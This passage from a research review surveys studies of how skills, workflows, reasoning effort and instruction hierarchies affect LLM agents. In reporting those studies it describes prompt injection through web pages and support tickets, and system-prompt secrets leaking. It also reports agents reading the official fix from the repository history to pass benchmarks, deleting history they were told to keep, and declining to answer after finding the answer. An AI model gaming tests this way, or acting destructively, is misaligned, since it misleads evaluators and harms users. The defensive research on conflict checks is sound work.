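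These comparisons suggest that procedures help mainly by supplying knowledge the agent lacks, if "knowledge" includes which commands work and in what order. Procedures may also help, to a lesser extent, by making the agent more consistent. An agent that could eventually work out a set-up sequence by trial and error will still succeed more often if it is given the sequence.

### A planning turn in an unfamiliar harness

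Having the model write a plan and then follow it is a cleaner test of steps that add no new information. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) did this with two open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters, which their developers had fine-tuned on records of coding agents at work. Such models often do worse in a harness they weren't trained on. One of the two was trained on runs from the OpenHands harness. It scored 49.7% on SWE-Bench Verified in that harness but 20.4% in a minimal one that accepts only shell commands.

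The planning turn raised success in all four comparisons. In Claude Code, success rose from 46.0% to 48.4% and from 50.8% to 52.8%. In OpenCode, another harness, it rose from 35.8% to 38.0% and from 26.2% to 28.0%. Each gain is nine to twelve more tasks out of 500. The average gain is 2.1 points, with a margin of error of about three points, so planning may have had no effect. If the gain is real, it fits the idea that a plan helps a model whose training doesn't suit its harness, and a more capable model would probably already have the habit that training left out.

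Thangarajah and colleagues then had stronger models write the plan for the same kind of executor. They report gains larger than the earlier losses from switching harnesses. A stronger model's plan can contain a better diagnosis of the bug, so here too the plan's content seems to matter more than simply having a plan.

### Recurring work

Skills for recurring work can also replace reasoning that the model would otherwise repeat each time. Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Wide, Not Deep*, tested this with GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.6-27B, two models whose reasoning can be switched off. They collected runs of 35 to 50 training tasks in each domain and had Claude Code look for recurring mistakes and write 40 to 130 lines of advice. They added the advice to the prompt of the same model with its reasoning off, then tested it on different tasks from the same domain, which is a harder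 test than repeating the tasks the skill came from.

| Model | Domain | No reasoning | Reasoning | Skill, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Household tasks in a text game | 56.7% | 71.3% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Spreadsheets | 44.7% | 61.3% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Telecom support | 19.2% | 45.0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Shop support | 32.5% | 35.0% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Household tasks in a text game | 82.7% | 77.3% | 98.0% |
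| Qwen3.6-27B | Spreadsheets | 64.0% | 56.0% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Telecom support | 88.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Shop support | 60.0% | 63.3% | 55.8% |

With the skill, GPT-5.4-mini gained between 55% and 100% of the advantage that reasoning gave, while writing roughly a quarter to a third as much text. With only 40 or 50 test tasks per domain and three runs of each, the differences in shop support could be due to chance, but the gains in the text game are larger than chance would explain.

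The skills again mix information with method. In the text game, a request to put "a cool tomato" in the microwave means that the agent must first cool the tomato in the fridge, which is a fact about the game. GPT-5.4-mini skipped this kind of step in 35.9% of the relevant tasks without the skill and in 11.5% with it. The skill also had a rule that would apply almost anywhere, for breaking out of repeated actions that change nothing, and such loops fell from 28.7% to 5.3%. This is one of the better examples of a general procedure raising success on routine work, and it comes from a small model with its reasoning off.

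GPT-5.4-mini still did better with reasoning in only two domains, telecom support and spreadsheets. Singh and colleagues suggest that these tasks depend on details of the individual case that no fixed text can cover in advance, such as which setting the customer has just changed.

They didn't test the skill together with reasoning, so their results can't show whether a model that reasons would still gain from it. *Learning by Doing* gives some evidence that it would. On one benchmark of business tasks, all three models tested solved more tasks with skills at low reasoning effort than without skills at maximum effort. More thinking doesn't reveal a fact the model can't infer. But those models were repeating the teacher's tasks, so the advantage may be smaller on new ones. The list of available skills also adds a fixed overhead to every model call, and on short tasks that overhead exceeded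 the saving.

### When the agent has to find the skill

Nearly all of these experiments gave the agent a suitable skill. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) criticizes the field for this, because in practice an agent chooses from whatever library is installed. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by replacing hand-picked skills with a search through 34,198 public ones. They ran each of 84 SkillsBench tasks three times per condition.

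| What Claude Opus 4.6 had | Success |
|---|---|
| Curated skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% |
| Curated skills, loaded if the agent chose to | 51.2% |
| Curated skills mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% |
| Search through public skills, with the curated ones included | 40.1% |
| Search through public skills only | 38.4% |
| No skills | 35.4% |

The gain shrank from 20 points to 3, and a 3-point difference could easily be due to chance with 252 runs per condition. Two weaker models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, scored slightly lower with public skills than with none.

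Part of the loss came from agents that didn't load the skills they were given. Claude loaded all the curated skills in only 49% of runs where they were available, and in 31% when irrelevant skills were mixed in. But loading a skill didn't guarantee a benefit. Kimi loaded skills more readily than Claude, and its success rate was the same whether or not the prompt told it to load them.

When Jiang and colleagues enlarged the set of available skills from 5 to 100, the share of opened skills that matched the task fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, yet success rose from 36.4% to 39.3%. This may be because the correct skills were always in the set and agents often opened them along with many others. The skills may also have contributed little to success, in which case opening the wrong ones would make little difference.

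Adapting a skill to the task can restore some of the benefit. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has no curated skills, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 57.7% to 65.5% when it searched the public collection for skills and refined them. But in the refinement method that Liu and colleagues found most useful, the agent explores the task before rewriting the skills to suit it, so some of the gain may come from the extra exploration rather than the skills.

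A skill's structure also matters, at least for how the agent works. *SkillJuror* (2026) compared different structures for the same content and found that they substantially changed the course of a run, and that these changes appeared before any in the overall success rate. As with planning instructions and context files, a change in behaviour need not bring more success. Length may affect success more directly. In the latest SkillsBench, tasks with short or medium-length skills gained about 20 points, while the five tasks with the longest skills gained 0.7. These were different tasks, so skill length may not be the reason.

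### Where routine gains appear

In *SKILLS* (2026), a study of telecom operations, skills helped most when they supplied rules that agents couldn't work out for themselves. For example, the operator ranked faults by giving platinum customers a weight of 10, gold customers 7 and silver customers 4. Skills helped less when the agent could solve the task from the description of the software interface or already did well.

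A capable model gains on ordinary work when the text it is given contains something it needs and can't easily discover during the task. This would explain why skills help on specialised work while context files and planning do so little for capable coding agents, which can find most of what they need in the repository. The text also has to be correct, and the agent has to load and use it. Even strong models can fail to use it. In the telecom study, reasoning models sometimes replaced the operator's own code for a five-minute interval with the international standard code, because the standard looked more correct.

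Steps that add no information help in fewer situations. They help an agent that stops too early or gets stuck, such as the smallest Nemotron on coding tasks or GPT-5.4-mini in the text game, and perhaps one working in an unfamiliar harness.

Sometimes a procedure gives the model information it lacks, such as the order of the steps. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* distinguishes skills that let Claude do something it couldn't do reliably from skills that put things it can already do into a team's preferred order. An example of the second kind is a skill for reviewing a confidentiality agreement against set criteria. A capable model could review the agreement without the skill, but it wouldn't know which criteria the team uses.

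## When do procedures make an agent worse?

A procedure can make an agent worse if its steps are wrong for the task. Even correct steps won't help if the agent never loads them, and following them may take more resources than the benefit justifies.

### Wrong steps

Agents did worse on a few SkillsBench tasks when they had skills, but the differences could easily be due to chance. *Thinking Outside the Box* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) measured the harm more directly by deliberately making some of the guidance wrong.

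The Box²-Bench benchmark supplies a workflow for each task, which is a list of eight steps specific to that task. One language model wrote a good workflow and a bad one, using only information the agent would also have. A stronger model then checked that the good one was useful and that the bad one was plausible but likely to spoil the result. In a bad workflow, the first four steps contribute little, the fifth contains a serious mistake, and the last three build on that mistake.

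Wang and colleagues test each model on the same tasks under five conditions: no workflow, the good one, the bad one, a partial one with only the first four steps of the good one, and a mixed one that follows those four with the last four steps of the bad one. For example, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 23 of 30 maths problems with no workflow, 25 with the good one, 10 with the bad one, 24 with the partial one and 13 with the mixed one.

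| Difference | What it measures | Problems | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good minus none | Benefit of good guidance | 25 − 23 = +2 | +6.7 |
| Bad minus none | Harm from bad guidance | 10 − 23 = −13 | −43.3 |
| Partial minus good | Effect of guidance stopping early | 24 − 25 = −1 | −3.3 |
| Mixed minus partial | Effect of guidance turning bad | 13 − 24 = −11 | −36.7 |

The full comparison covers three models and four kinds of task.

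| Tasks | Model | Score with no workflow | Good minus none | Bad minus none | Mixed minus partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 76.7% | +6.7 | −43.3 | −36.7 |
| Maths | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.7% | +3.3 | −10.0 | −10.0 |
| Maths | GLM 5.2 | 80.0% | 0.0 | −40.0 | −26.7 |
| Coding | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.0% | −6.7 | −10.0 | −3.3 |
| Coding | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26.7% | +10.0 | −13.3 | −10.0 |
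| Coding | GLM 5.2 | 23.3% | 0.0 | −3.3 | +6.7 |
| Web search | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 46.7% | 0.0 | −10.0 | 0.0 |
| Web search | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.0% | +3.3 | −10.0 | −6.7 |
| Web search | GLM 5.2 | 13.3% | +3.3 | −3.3 | −3.3 |
| Office tools | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74.4% | +5.9 | −8.8 | −7.3 |
| Office tools | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 69.3% | +13.7 | −12.0 | −13.2 |
| Office tools | GLM 5.2 | 45.6% | +16.8 | −2.3 | −8.7 |

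Good workflows raised the score in eight of the twelve comparisons, and bad ones lowered it in all twelve, by 2.3 to 43.3 points. On average, a good workflow added about 5 points and a bad one took away about 14.

Most of the individual differences are too small to trust. Each comparison has only 30 tasks, so one task changes the score by 3.3 points, and three of the eight gains come from a single task each. A drop of 10 points is also weak evidence. If the bad workflow made a model fail three tasks it otherwise solved, and solve no new ones, an exact sign test gives p = 0.25. With no new tasks solved, p falls below 0.05 only after six such losses, or 20 points, and only the maths drops for Gemini and GLM are that large. Still, twelve drops in twelve comparisons are hard to explain by chance, even though the three models shared the same tasks and workflows.

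The harm comes partly from false information in the procedure. One problem asked for the number of permutations of six numbers whose order divides 6, but the second half of the workflow misstated the condition as an order of exactly 6. A small model solved this problem in 1 of 16 attempts. In the one run that Wang and colleagues print, the model noticed the inconsistency but followed the workflow anyway. A developer's general instruction to plan and check would probably do less damage, because it doesn't include claims about the specific task.

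Wang and colleagues also designed the mistakes to look like ordinary guidance, which makes their test close to a trap, and they don't estimate how often real procedures contain such mistakes. Losses were largest in maths, where no tool result could correct the model. Losses in coding were smaller, at 3 to 13 points, perhaps because running the code exposed some of the mistakes or because two of the models had solved few of the coding tasks to begin with.

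Wang and colleagues' figures give little support to their explanation that models keep relying on a workflow because its early steps were useful. If useful early steps made models rely on the rest, a bad second half should do more damage after a good opening than after the uninformative opening of a bad workflow. It did less damage in eight of the twelve comparisons and more in only two. A simpler explanation is that the models tend to follow whatever step comes next. Models given only the first half of a good workflow also scored, on average, within 0.1 points of those given all of it, so a shorter procedure might keep most of the benefit and leave less room for mistakes.

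The gains with office tools are some evidence against the view that steps don't help capable models on ordinary work. All three models improved, and the workflows contained only information that the models could have found in the task. The workflows had the model read records before changing them, apply the policy to every record and re-read the result. But a missed record or a wrong recipient may produce no error message, in which case these tasks aren't routine in the strict sense. The stronger model that reviewed the workflows may also have added its own judgement about each task.

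Larger models were no more resistant to bad workflows than smaller ones. Wang and colleagues tested three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model on 500 tasks in a simulated online shop. The bad workflow lowered the smallest model's score by 5.6 points, the middle one's by 9.8 and the largest one's by 11.4, each with a margin of error of about five points. The larger models had somewhat further to fall because they started from higher scores.

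### Training a model to ignore bad steps

A model that ignored every workflow would avoid the harm of bad ones but lose the benefit of good ones. Wang and colleagues tested whether two small Qwen models could learn to tell good workflows from bad. They first fine-tuned each model on examples that paired a bad workflow with a correct solution, then used reinforcement learning, again with bad workflows, and rewarded the model only for the outcome. Neither model saw a good workflow during training.

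| Stage | Maths: none | Good | Bad | Shop: none | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.7% | 80.0% | 46.7% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 15.4% |
| After fine-tuning | 73.3% | 70.0% | 66.7% | 30.8% | 33.6% | 30.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.3% | 80.0% | 56.7% | 32.0% | 34.8% | 30.8% |

In maths, fine-tuning reduced the harm from a bad workflow from 20.0 points to 6.7, but a good workflow, which had raised the score by 13.3 points, now lowered it by 3.3. After reinforcement learning, the good workflow raised the score again, by 6.7 points, but the harm from the bad one grew to 16.7. The maths test has only 30 problems, so each of these changes reflects different results on just a few problems.

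The shop results are firmer and more encouraging. Fine-tuning nearly doubled the success rate when the workflow was bad and lowered it by only two points when the workflow was good. A developer who expects some workflows to be wrong would gladly accept that trade-off. The benefit of a good workflow shrank from 10.4 points to 2.8, mainly because the model had become better at shopping without one.

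### Mistakes nobody planned

Real skills also mislead agents, and the ones that do usually look relevant. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks from two skill benchmarks, adding public skills whose descriptions resembled those of the benchmarks' curated skills. After removing doubtful cases and duplicates, they found 125 cases where the agent failed with one skill but passed the same task with no skill or a different one.

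In 86 of these failures, the skill led the agent to omit or incorrectly implement something the task required, such as a calculation or an output format. Another 24 involved files in the wrong place. The failures were hand-picked, so these counts don't show how often skills cause failures. Some may also be bad luck, because an agent can fail a task once and pass it the next time with the same skill. Jiang and colleagues add that a sound skill can fail when an agent follows it too rigidly.

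A rule meant to make an agent cautious can also make it less accurate. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks, one of which includes an instruction not to guess. On that benchmark, some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, declined to answer even after finding the right information, because they weren't sure it was sufficient. The rule lowered their accuracy, but it might be worth keeping where wrong answers do serious harm.

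### Steps that never load

An agent that doesn't load a procedure usually does no worse than one that never had it, but the failure is dangerous when the developer is relying on the procedure. At PagerDuty, Martinelli Benedetti tested whether Claude Code would load the company's standards for web code more reliably from a single skill or from several, one for each area. In both versions, a hook reminded the agent of the standards at every user request.

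She wrote fifteen prompts, three in each of five areas: dependencies, governance, monitoring, code style and testing. In each area, two prompts described ordinary work, such as setting up error tracking before a launch, and the third asked for a shortcut that the standards forbid, such as installing a charting library without approval. None of the prompts mentioned the standards. Each prompt ran unattended three times per version, for 45 runs per version. Scripts checked which skills the agent loaded, and a separate model scored the agent's compliance with the standards from 1 to 5.

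With the single skill, the agent loaded the right standards in all 45 runs. With several skills, it did so in 42 of 45. It loaded no skill in three runs, although in one of these it found and read the standards by itself. In a fourth run, it loaded a skill but chose the wrong standards. When the right skill loaded, compliance was practically equal, at 4.04 with the single skill and 4.07 with several. In the three runs where no skill loaded, compliance averaged 1.3.

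Martinelli Benedetti concludes that splitting the standards made loading less reliable, but the difference between 45 and 42 runs that loaded a skill doesn't establish that. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.24, so chance could reasonably explain the difference. The three runs that loaded no skill came from two prompts, a testing task and the style shortcut.

The 1.3 is also unreliable because it averages only three scores (1, 1 and 2). The agent found the standards by itself in the run that scored 2, and runs that loaded the skill scored only 3 on the same prompt. The gap between 4.04 and 1.3 therefore partly reflects harder prompts, as well as missing information about the company's conventions. To measure what the standards contribute, PagerDuty would have needed to test a version designed without them, but both versions had them.

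The experiment exposed an ordinary fault in PagerDuty's own documents. Agents took the style shortcut more often than the other four, and at nearly the same rate in both versions. The written standard for code style no longer matched the check that enforced it, so an agent couldn't easily satisfy both. Reviewers had missed this because they read the documents one at a time.

### Large libraries

PagerDuty's agent had a handful of skills to choose from. In *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, Song and Wei (2026) tested much larger collections at Databricks, a data company. They selected 38 combinations of a SkillsBench task and a model, either Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, in which the skills clearly helped. They then added skills from other tasks until the library held 202.

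| Skills available | Loaded only helpful skills | Loaded at least one other skill | Loaded none | Drop in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful ones only | 88.0% | 0.0% | 12.0% | |
| 52 | 80.3% | 3.7% | 16.1% | 8 points |
| 102 | 64.4% | 7.3% | 28.3% | 14 points |
| 202 | 52.6% | 8.9% | 38.5% | 21 points |

Song and Wei attribute about 14 points of the 21-point drop to loading the wrong skills or none, and 7 to doing worse even with the same pattern of loading. Only the 14-point part is distinguishable from zero.

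The averages combine two models that behaved differently. With 202 skills, Haiku loaded none in 65.9% of runs, up from 19.1%, and those runs almost always failed. Sonnet kept loading skills but loaded a wrong one in 14% of runs. It loaded none in only ten runs, eight of which succeeded, so it may have skipped skills mostly when it didn't need them. Sonnet's overall drop was 15 points, but with so few tasks the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 11 points to a loss of 41. The evidence that large libraries hurt agents is therefore much stronger for Haiku, the weaker model.

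The experiment also gives little evidence of how much a large skill library typically hurts performance. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review, calls it a conditional case study because Song and Wei kept only tasks where the skills had already helped. On other tasks, failing to load a skill would have hurt the agent less.

Other papers report a similar failure but differ on how many skills it takes. In *Skill-Use* (2026), most of the drop came between one skill and ten, with little change up to thirty, and most failures came from agents loading no skill. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, describes a test in which selection accuracy was 96% to 98% with 16 to 32 skills, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. The threshold probably depends on how much the skills' descriptions overlap. In *SkillCoach* (2026), adding irrelevant skills lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for choosing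 the right ones from 98 to 78.

*Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) found that a filter that preselects skills before the agent starts worked better than an instruction to plan which skills to use. Hiding only the irrelevant skill descriptions largely restored loading, which suggests that the descriptions themselves distract the agent. However, the filter can remove a skill that the agent needs later.

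### Steps that cost more than they return

A procedure can make an agent less efficient even when its steps are correct. Context files raised the cost of coding tasks by about a fifth with no detectable gain in success. Dong and colleagues collected 182 cases in which the agent passed a task with a particular skill but used more time and tokens than it did with no skill or a different one. In every case, at least one of the two more than doubled. The length of the skill's text explained only about a quarter of the cases. In 114 of the 182, the agent did more than the task needed, most often by checking too much.

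Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that explicitly verified their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. This seems to show that checking helps, but the figures come from comparing runs after the fact. An agent that gets stuck early has nothing to verify, so successful runs would contain more checking even if the checks did nothing.

Developers can also make an agent deliberate more by raising the model's reasoning-effort setting. This isn't a procedure, but developers do it for much the same reason that they tell agents to plan and check. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher settings for Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, all released in 2025. More effort produced equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and higher accuracy in the other 15, so it seems to have given no dependable benefit. They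 overstate this result when they write in their abstract that more effort reduced accuracy in most runs, because the 21 include ties.

Newer models do benefit more often. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), high effort raised the scores of five of six models by 2.7 to 5.7 points but lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7. On tasks that called for initiative, Kimi wrote 26% more text at high effort but made 54 tool calls per run instead of 89, and its success rate fell from 52% to 27%. The extra thinking there seems to have taken the place of some of the work.

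*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from 2026 and found that they often solved more tasks in total at higher effort, but failed some they had solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest setting failed eight tasks it had solved at its second-highest, and solved five it had failed. The new failures may be mostly due to chance, because each agent attempted each task only once. When Sun and colleagues repeated runs on another benchmark, agents failed previously solved tasks at about the rate expected from chance.

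The extra cost is much clearer. On coding benchmark tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every effort setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at very high effort. Agents checked their work more at higher effort, both on tasks they solved regardless of effort and on tasks they failed regardless of effort. An agent can also check more and still miss the requirement that matters. GLM-5.2 passed a repository cleanup task at lower effort, but at maximum effort it ran more checks and deleted part of the history that the task required it to keep.

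Some of the apparent benefit of higher effort came from the model looking up the answer instead of working it out. The original coding benchmark left the official fix in the repository's history, and GPT-5.6-sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at very high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted network access, the model's success rate at very high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

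Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if an external check fails. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4%. Part of the gain must come from having a second attempt. The method also needs a check that catches the failure. At a trap, the check would miss it, so the second attempt would never begin.

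More effort didn't help much with one kind of misleading request either. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 mini reports of bugs that didn't exist. The model correctly left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at low effort and 65.8% at the highest setting, a difference well within the margin of error. Changing the prompt helped more, probably because the agent needed to know that making no change was acceptable.

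## Do procedures help when instructions conflict or a request exceeds the agent's authority?

When two instructions conflict, agents often follow the wrong one. If the rules are simple, a separate check for conflicts prevents most of these failures. The evidence is weaker for overreach, where no instruction contradicts the request but the agent does more than the user authorized.

A high failure rate doesn't show that a procedure would help, and several of the main studies in this area measured only the failures.

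### Finding, ranking and obeying instructions

An instruction hierarchy ranks sources of instructions to determine which instruction a model should follow when two conflict. Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024 that system messages should outrank user messages, which should outrank tool outputs. If an agent reads a web page containing the line "email this file to me", it should ignore that line, because the user didn't ask for it.

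Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, divide obedience to this ranking into three stages. The model identifies the relevant instructions in the conversation, determines which of them are active, and then writes a reply or calls a tool in line with the active ones. An instruction is active if no higher-ranked instruction conflicts with it.

The first stage is harder than it sounds because the same text can be an instruction or just information, depending on the context. Suppose a system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the company, and an outsider emails to ask when the next model will be released. If the user wants a summary of new emails, the agent only has to report the question. If the user wants the agent to reply to new emails, the question becomes a request to disclose the date, which the system prompt forbids.

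The remedy depends on the stage at which the model fails. A reminder may be enough for a model that has lost track of a rule, while one that ranks its instructions wrongly may need a clearer statement of which source takes priority. If a model makes the right decision but still breaks the rule, a person or a program has to check what it wrote.

To find out which stage fails, Kariyappa and Suh used conversations in which the system prompt sets a rule and the user's last message asks for something that breaks it. They put zero, four or eight unrelated exchanges between the two. A language model then read the reasoning behind each failed answer and labelled the first stage that went wrong.

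Failures generally became more common as more exchanges separated the conflicting instructions, but the cause depended on the model. When no exchanges separated them, Qwen3.6-35B usually failed by identifying both instructions but resolving the conflict wrongly. With more exchanges, it increasingly failed to identify the relevant instructions. On tests that involved protecting a secret, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly failed by making the right decision and then not carrying it out. In one case, the system prompt defined a secret access code and prohibited including it in any response. The user asked for pseudocode describing the system prompt. The model's reasoning included the rule against revealing the code, but its pseudocode still contained the code.

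A model's written reasoning isn't a complete record of how it reached its answer, so these labels are only a rough guide to causes. They do suggest that no single remedy will work for every model.

### How often agents follow the wrong instruction

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, argue that a ranking with three or four levels is too coarse for agents that take instructions from configuration files, skills, tools and other agents. Their benchmark, ManyIH-Bench, has 853 tasks. Each instruction that can conflict with another has a numbered priority tag, and the prompt includes the rule that the lower number wins. In 427 of the tasks, the agent solves a short Python problem under conflicting style rules, such as two-space and four-space indentation, with up to 12 priority levels. The other 426 tasks add conflicts to instructions written for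 46 real agents, with up to seven priority levels.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of thirteen models, passed 42.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.2%. These figures understate how well the models resolve conflicts, because an agent passes a task only if it satisfies every active instruction. The tasks based on real agents have about thirteen active instructions each. An agent that satisfied each instruction 93% of the time, independently, would pass 39% of such tasks.

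A further experiment comes closer to measuring the effect of the conflicts themselves. Zhang and colleagues kept the number of style rules the agent had to obey constant, but raised the number of priority levels from six to twelve and the number of conflicts from zero to as many as eleven. Accuracy fell by 6.8 to 24.1 points, depending on the model. The prompts also contained more instructions, so some of the drop may come from the extra text.

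*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested whether models follow the usual ranking of instructions, with the system prompt first, then the user, then tool output. It ran 32 model configurations five times each on 2,323 tasks with conflicting instructions and 365 similar tasks without a conflict. On average, models followed the system prompt over the user in 84.6% of tests, and the user over text planted in a tool's output in 69.6%. They succeeded in more than 96% of tests without a conflict. Scores across both kinds of conflict ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular model will perform.

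Some of these failures matter much more than others. When a customer's support ticket contained an instruction to close other people's tickets, models refused 94.0% of the time. When a tool's output contained an instruction to answer in a different language, they resisted only 45.9% of the time. For a developer worried mainly about harmful actions, the results for those actions are therefore more useful than the overall score. Models also obeyed a system prompt that banned all tool calls only 53.2% of the time, compared with 89.5% when it banned a single tool.

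*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) shows why the ranking can fail even when the conflict is obvious. A system prompt usually differs from a user's message in three ways at once: it comes first, it has a different role in the chat format, and its text reads like a policy. The researchers varied these features separately on 14 open-weight models while keeping the wording of the instructions fixed. The study covers 1,080 scenarios and almost 1.9 million replies.

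The position of conflicting instructions strongly affected which one models followed. When two conflicting lines were in the same message and models followed one of them, they chose the first 72% to 95% of the time. When the lines were in separate messages, they chose the first 23% to 63% of the time. Alibaba's Qwen 3 models followed a policy at the start of the system message over a later line in 6% to 17% of conflicts, and Qwen 3.5 models did so in 12% to 42%. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank system messages above user messages, followed the policy in 63% and 76% of conflicts.

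The system role sometimes seemed to weaken the policy. In tasks where the agent had to call a tool or write a file, every model followed the policy less often, by 6 to 49 points, when it came first in the system message than when the same labelled text came first in a user message. The role may matter less here than the tool descriptions, which the chat formats also put in the system message.

Most of the prompts didn't tell the model which source to prefer, so these percentages are not error rates. A person might also treat a later line as a correction. But a developer who expects an approval rule to take priority because it is in the system prompt could be badly mistaken, at least with these models. The agent is also unlikely to reveal the problem, since at most 2.9% of replies mentioned the conflict or hedged, as measured by keywords.

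### When opposed instructions make no difference

Conflicting instructions don't always change what an agent does. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions. In 1,450 of them, a CLAUDE.md file contained an instruction to begin every new or modified function with a particular comment, for an internal audit system. In some sessions, AGENTS.md contained an instruction not to put such comments inside functions.

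In the main comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to 63.7% of functions without the conflict and 64.1% with it. This null result is stronger than most because McMillan also calculated a Bayes factor, finding that the data were about 19 times more likely if the opposed instruction had no effect than under the alternative he specified. File size, the position of the instruction and the number of files also made no detectable difference.

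The agent may have had a good reason to ignore the opposing instruction, which was only a general preference for clean code. The audit comment was a specific requirement with a stated purpose, so a sensible reader might treat it as an exception. A conflict between more evenly matched instructions could have had a larger effect. Neither file clearly outranked the other, so the study also can't show whether the agent respected authority.

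More than a third of the functions lacked the comment even when nothing conflicted with the instruction to include it. Compliance was 71.3% when the agent built a new analytics page and 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall as the agent wrote more functions in a session, although the pattern varied by task. An agent that breaks a rule when there is a conflict may have forgotten the rule, which is another reason to test the same task without the conflict.

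### More thinking helps when the ranking is explicit

None of the studies by Zhang, Laddha or McMillan gave agents written steps for resolving conflicts. Zhang and colleagues varied how much the models reasoned, which is the closest their benchmark comes to testing whether deliberation helps. GPT-5.4 passed 15.5% of the coding tasks with reasoning off and 60.9% at high effort.

The accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead fell when reasoning went from off to low effort, then recovered at medium and high. With reasoning off, both models wrote out each conflict and its resolution in the visible answer before writing any code, but they stopped doing so at low effort. Working through the conflicts one at a time seems to have helped, whether the model did it in its reasoning or in the visible answer. If so, a written instruction to list each conflict and compare the priorities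 might help a model that doesn't already do this, but the study didn't test one.

Laddha and colleagues also found that thinking helped when the prompt stated the priorities. When the prompt numbered the priorities and said that the lower number wins, thinking raised the share of Qwen3.5-122B's replies that followed the higher-priority instruction from 75.7% to 95.4%, counting only replies that followed one of the instructions. When the prompt gave no priorities, thinking made four of five Qwen 3 models follow the system policy more often, but made five of seven Qwen 3.5 models follow it less often. The models used different sampling settings with thinking on and off, so thinking may not be the only cause of these changes.

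More deliberation therefore seems to help a model apply a ranking it has been given. It helps less when the model has to realise for itself that one source should outrank another, much as extra effort barely helped GPT-5.4 mini recognise reports of bugs that didn't exist.

### A separate check for conflicts

The best evidence for a procedure comes from the second half of Kariyappa and Suh's paper. They first gave Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight Google model, a system prompt telling it to respond only in English, and later had a user ask for the previous answer in French. The model stuck to English 61.7% of the time when one unrelated exchange came between the two instructions, and never when there were eight. But when they asked the same model whether the user's message conflicted with an earlier instruction, it was almost always right, so it had the information it needed but didn't apply it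 while answering.

They then tested three ways of making the model apply it:

- The generic warning is a fixed message after the user's request, reminding the model to follow the higher-ranked instruction if there is a conflict.
- The input check has a second copy of the model read the same conversation while the first is answering. If the second copy finds a conflict, the software discards the answer, adds a warning about that conflict and starts again.
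- The output check has the model review its own draft against the higher-ranked instructions and rewrite it if it breaks one.

Both checks are enforced procedures because the software runs them every time. They add no facts about the task, since the model finds the conflict in text it already has. The generic warning states the rule without the steps, so it provides a comparison group that most tests of procedures lack.

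On rules about format and wording, such as using only capital letters or avoiding a certain word, the generic warning reduced violations sharply. The input check reduced them further, and the output check reduced them most, by 81% to 99% across Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. Repeating the rule near the end of the conversation cannot explain the checks' extra benefit, because the warning did that too. Some of the benefit could come from the second attempt that the checks gave the model.

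The results were weaker when the system prompt required the model to keep a phrase secret. Gemma and GPT-5.3 rarely failed these tests in the first place. The generic warning sometimes made Claude worse. Both checks reduced Claude's failures but left many, often because they approved a refusal that quoted the secret phrase.

| Model | Kind of rule | Input check: conflicts found | False warnings | Output check: conflicts found | False warnings |
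|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | Format and wording | 99.6% | 0.2% | 97.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Format and wording | 98.2% | 12.2% | 88.7% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.3 | Format and wording | 99.4% | 2.4% | 96.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Protecting secrets | 96.1% | 0.1% | 94.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Protecting secrets | 79.3% | 0.4% | 73.5% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.3 | Protecting secrets | 93.0% | 0.1% | 90.9% | 0.0% |

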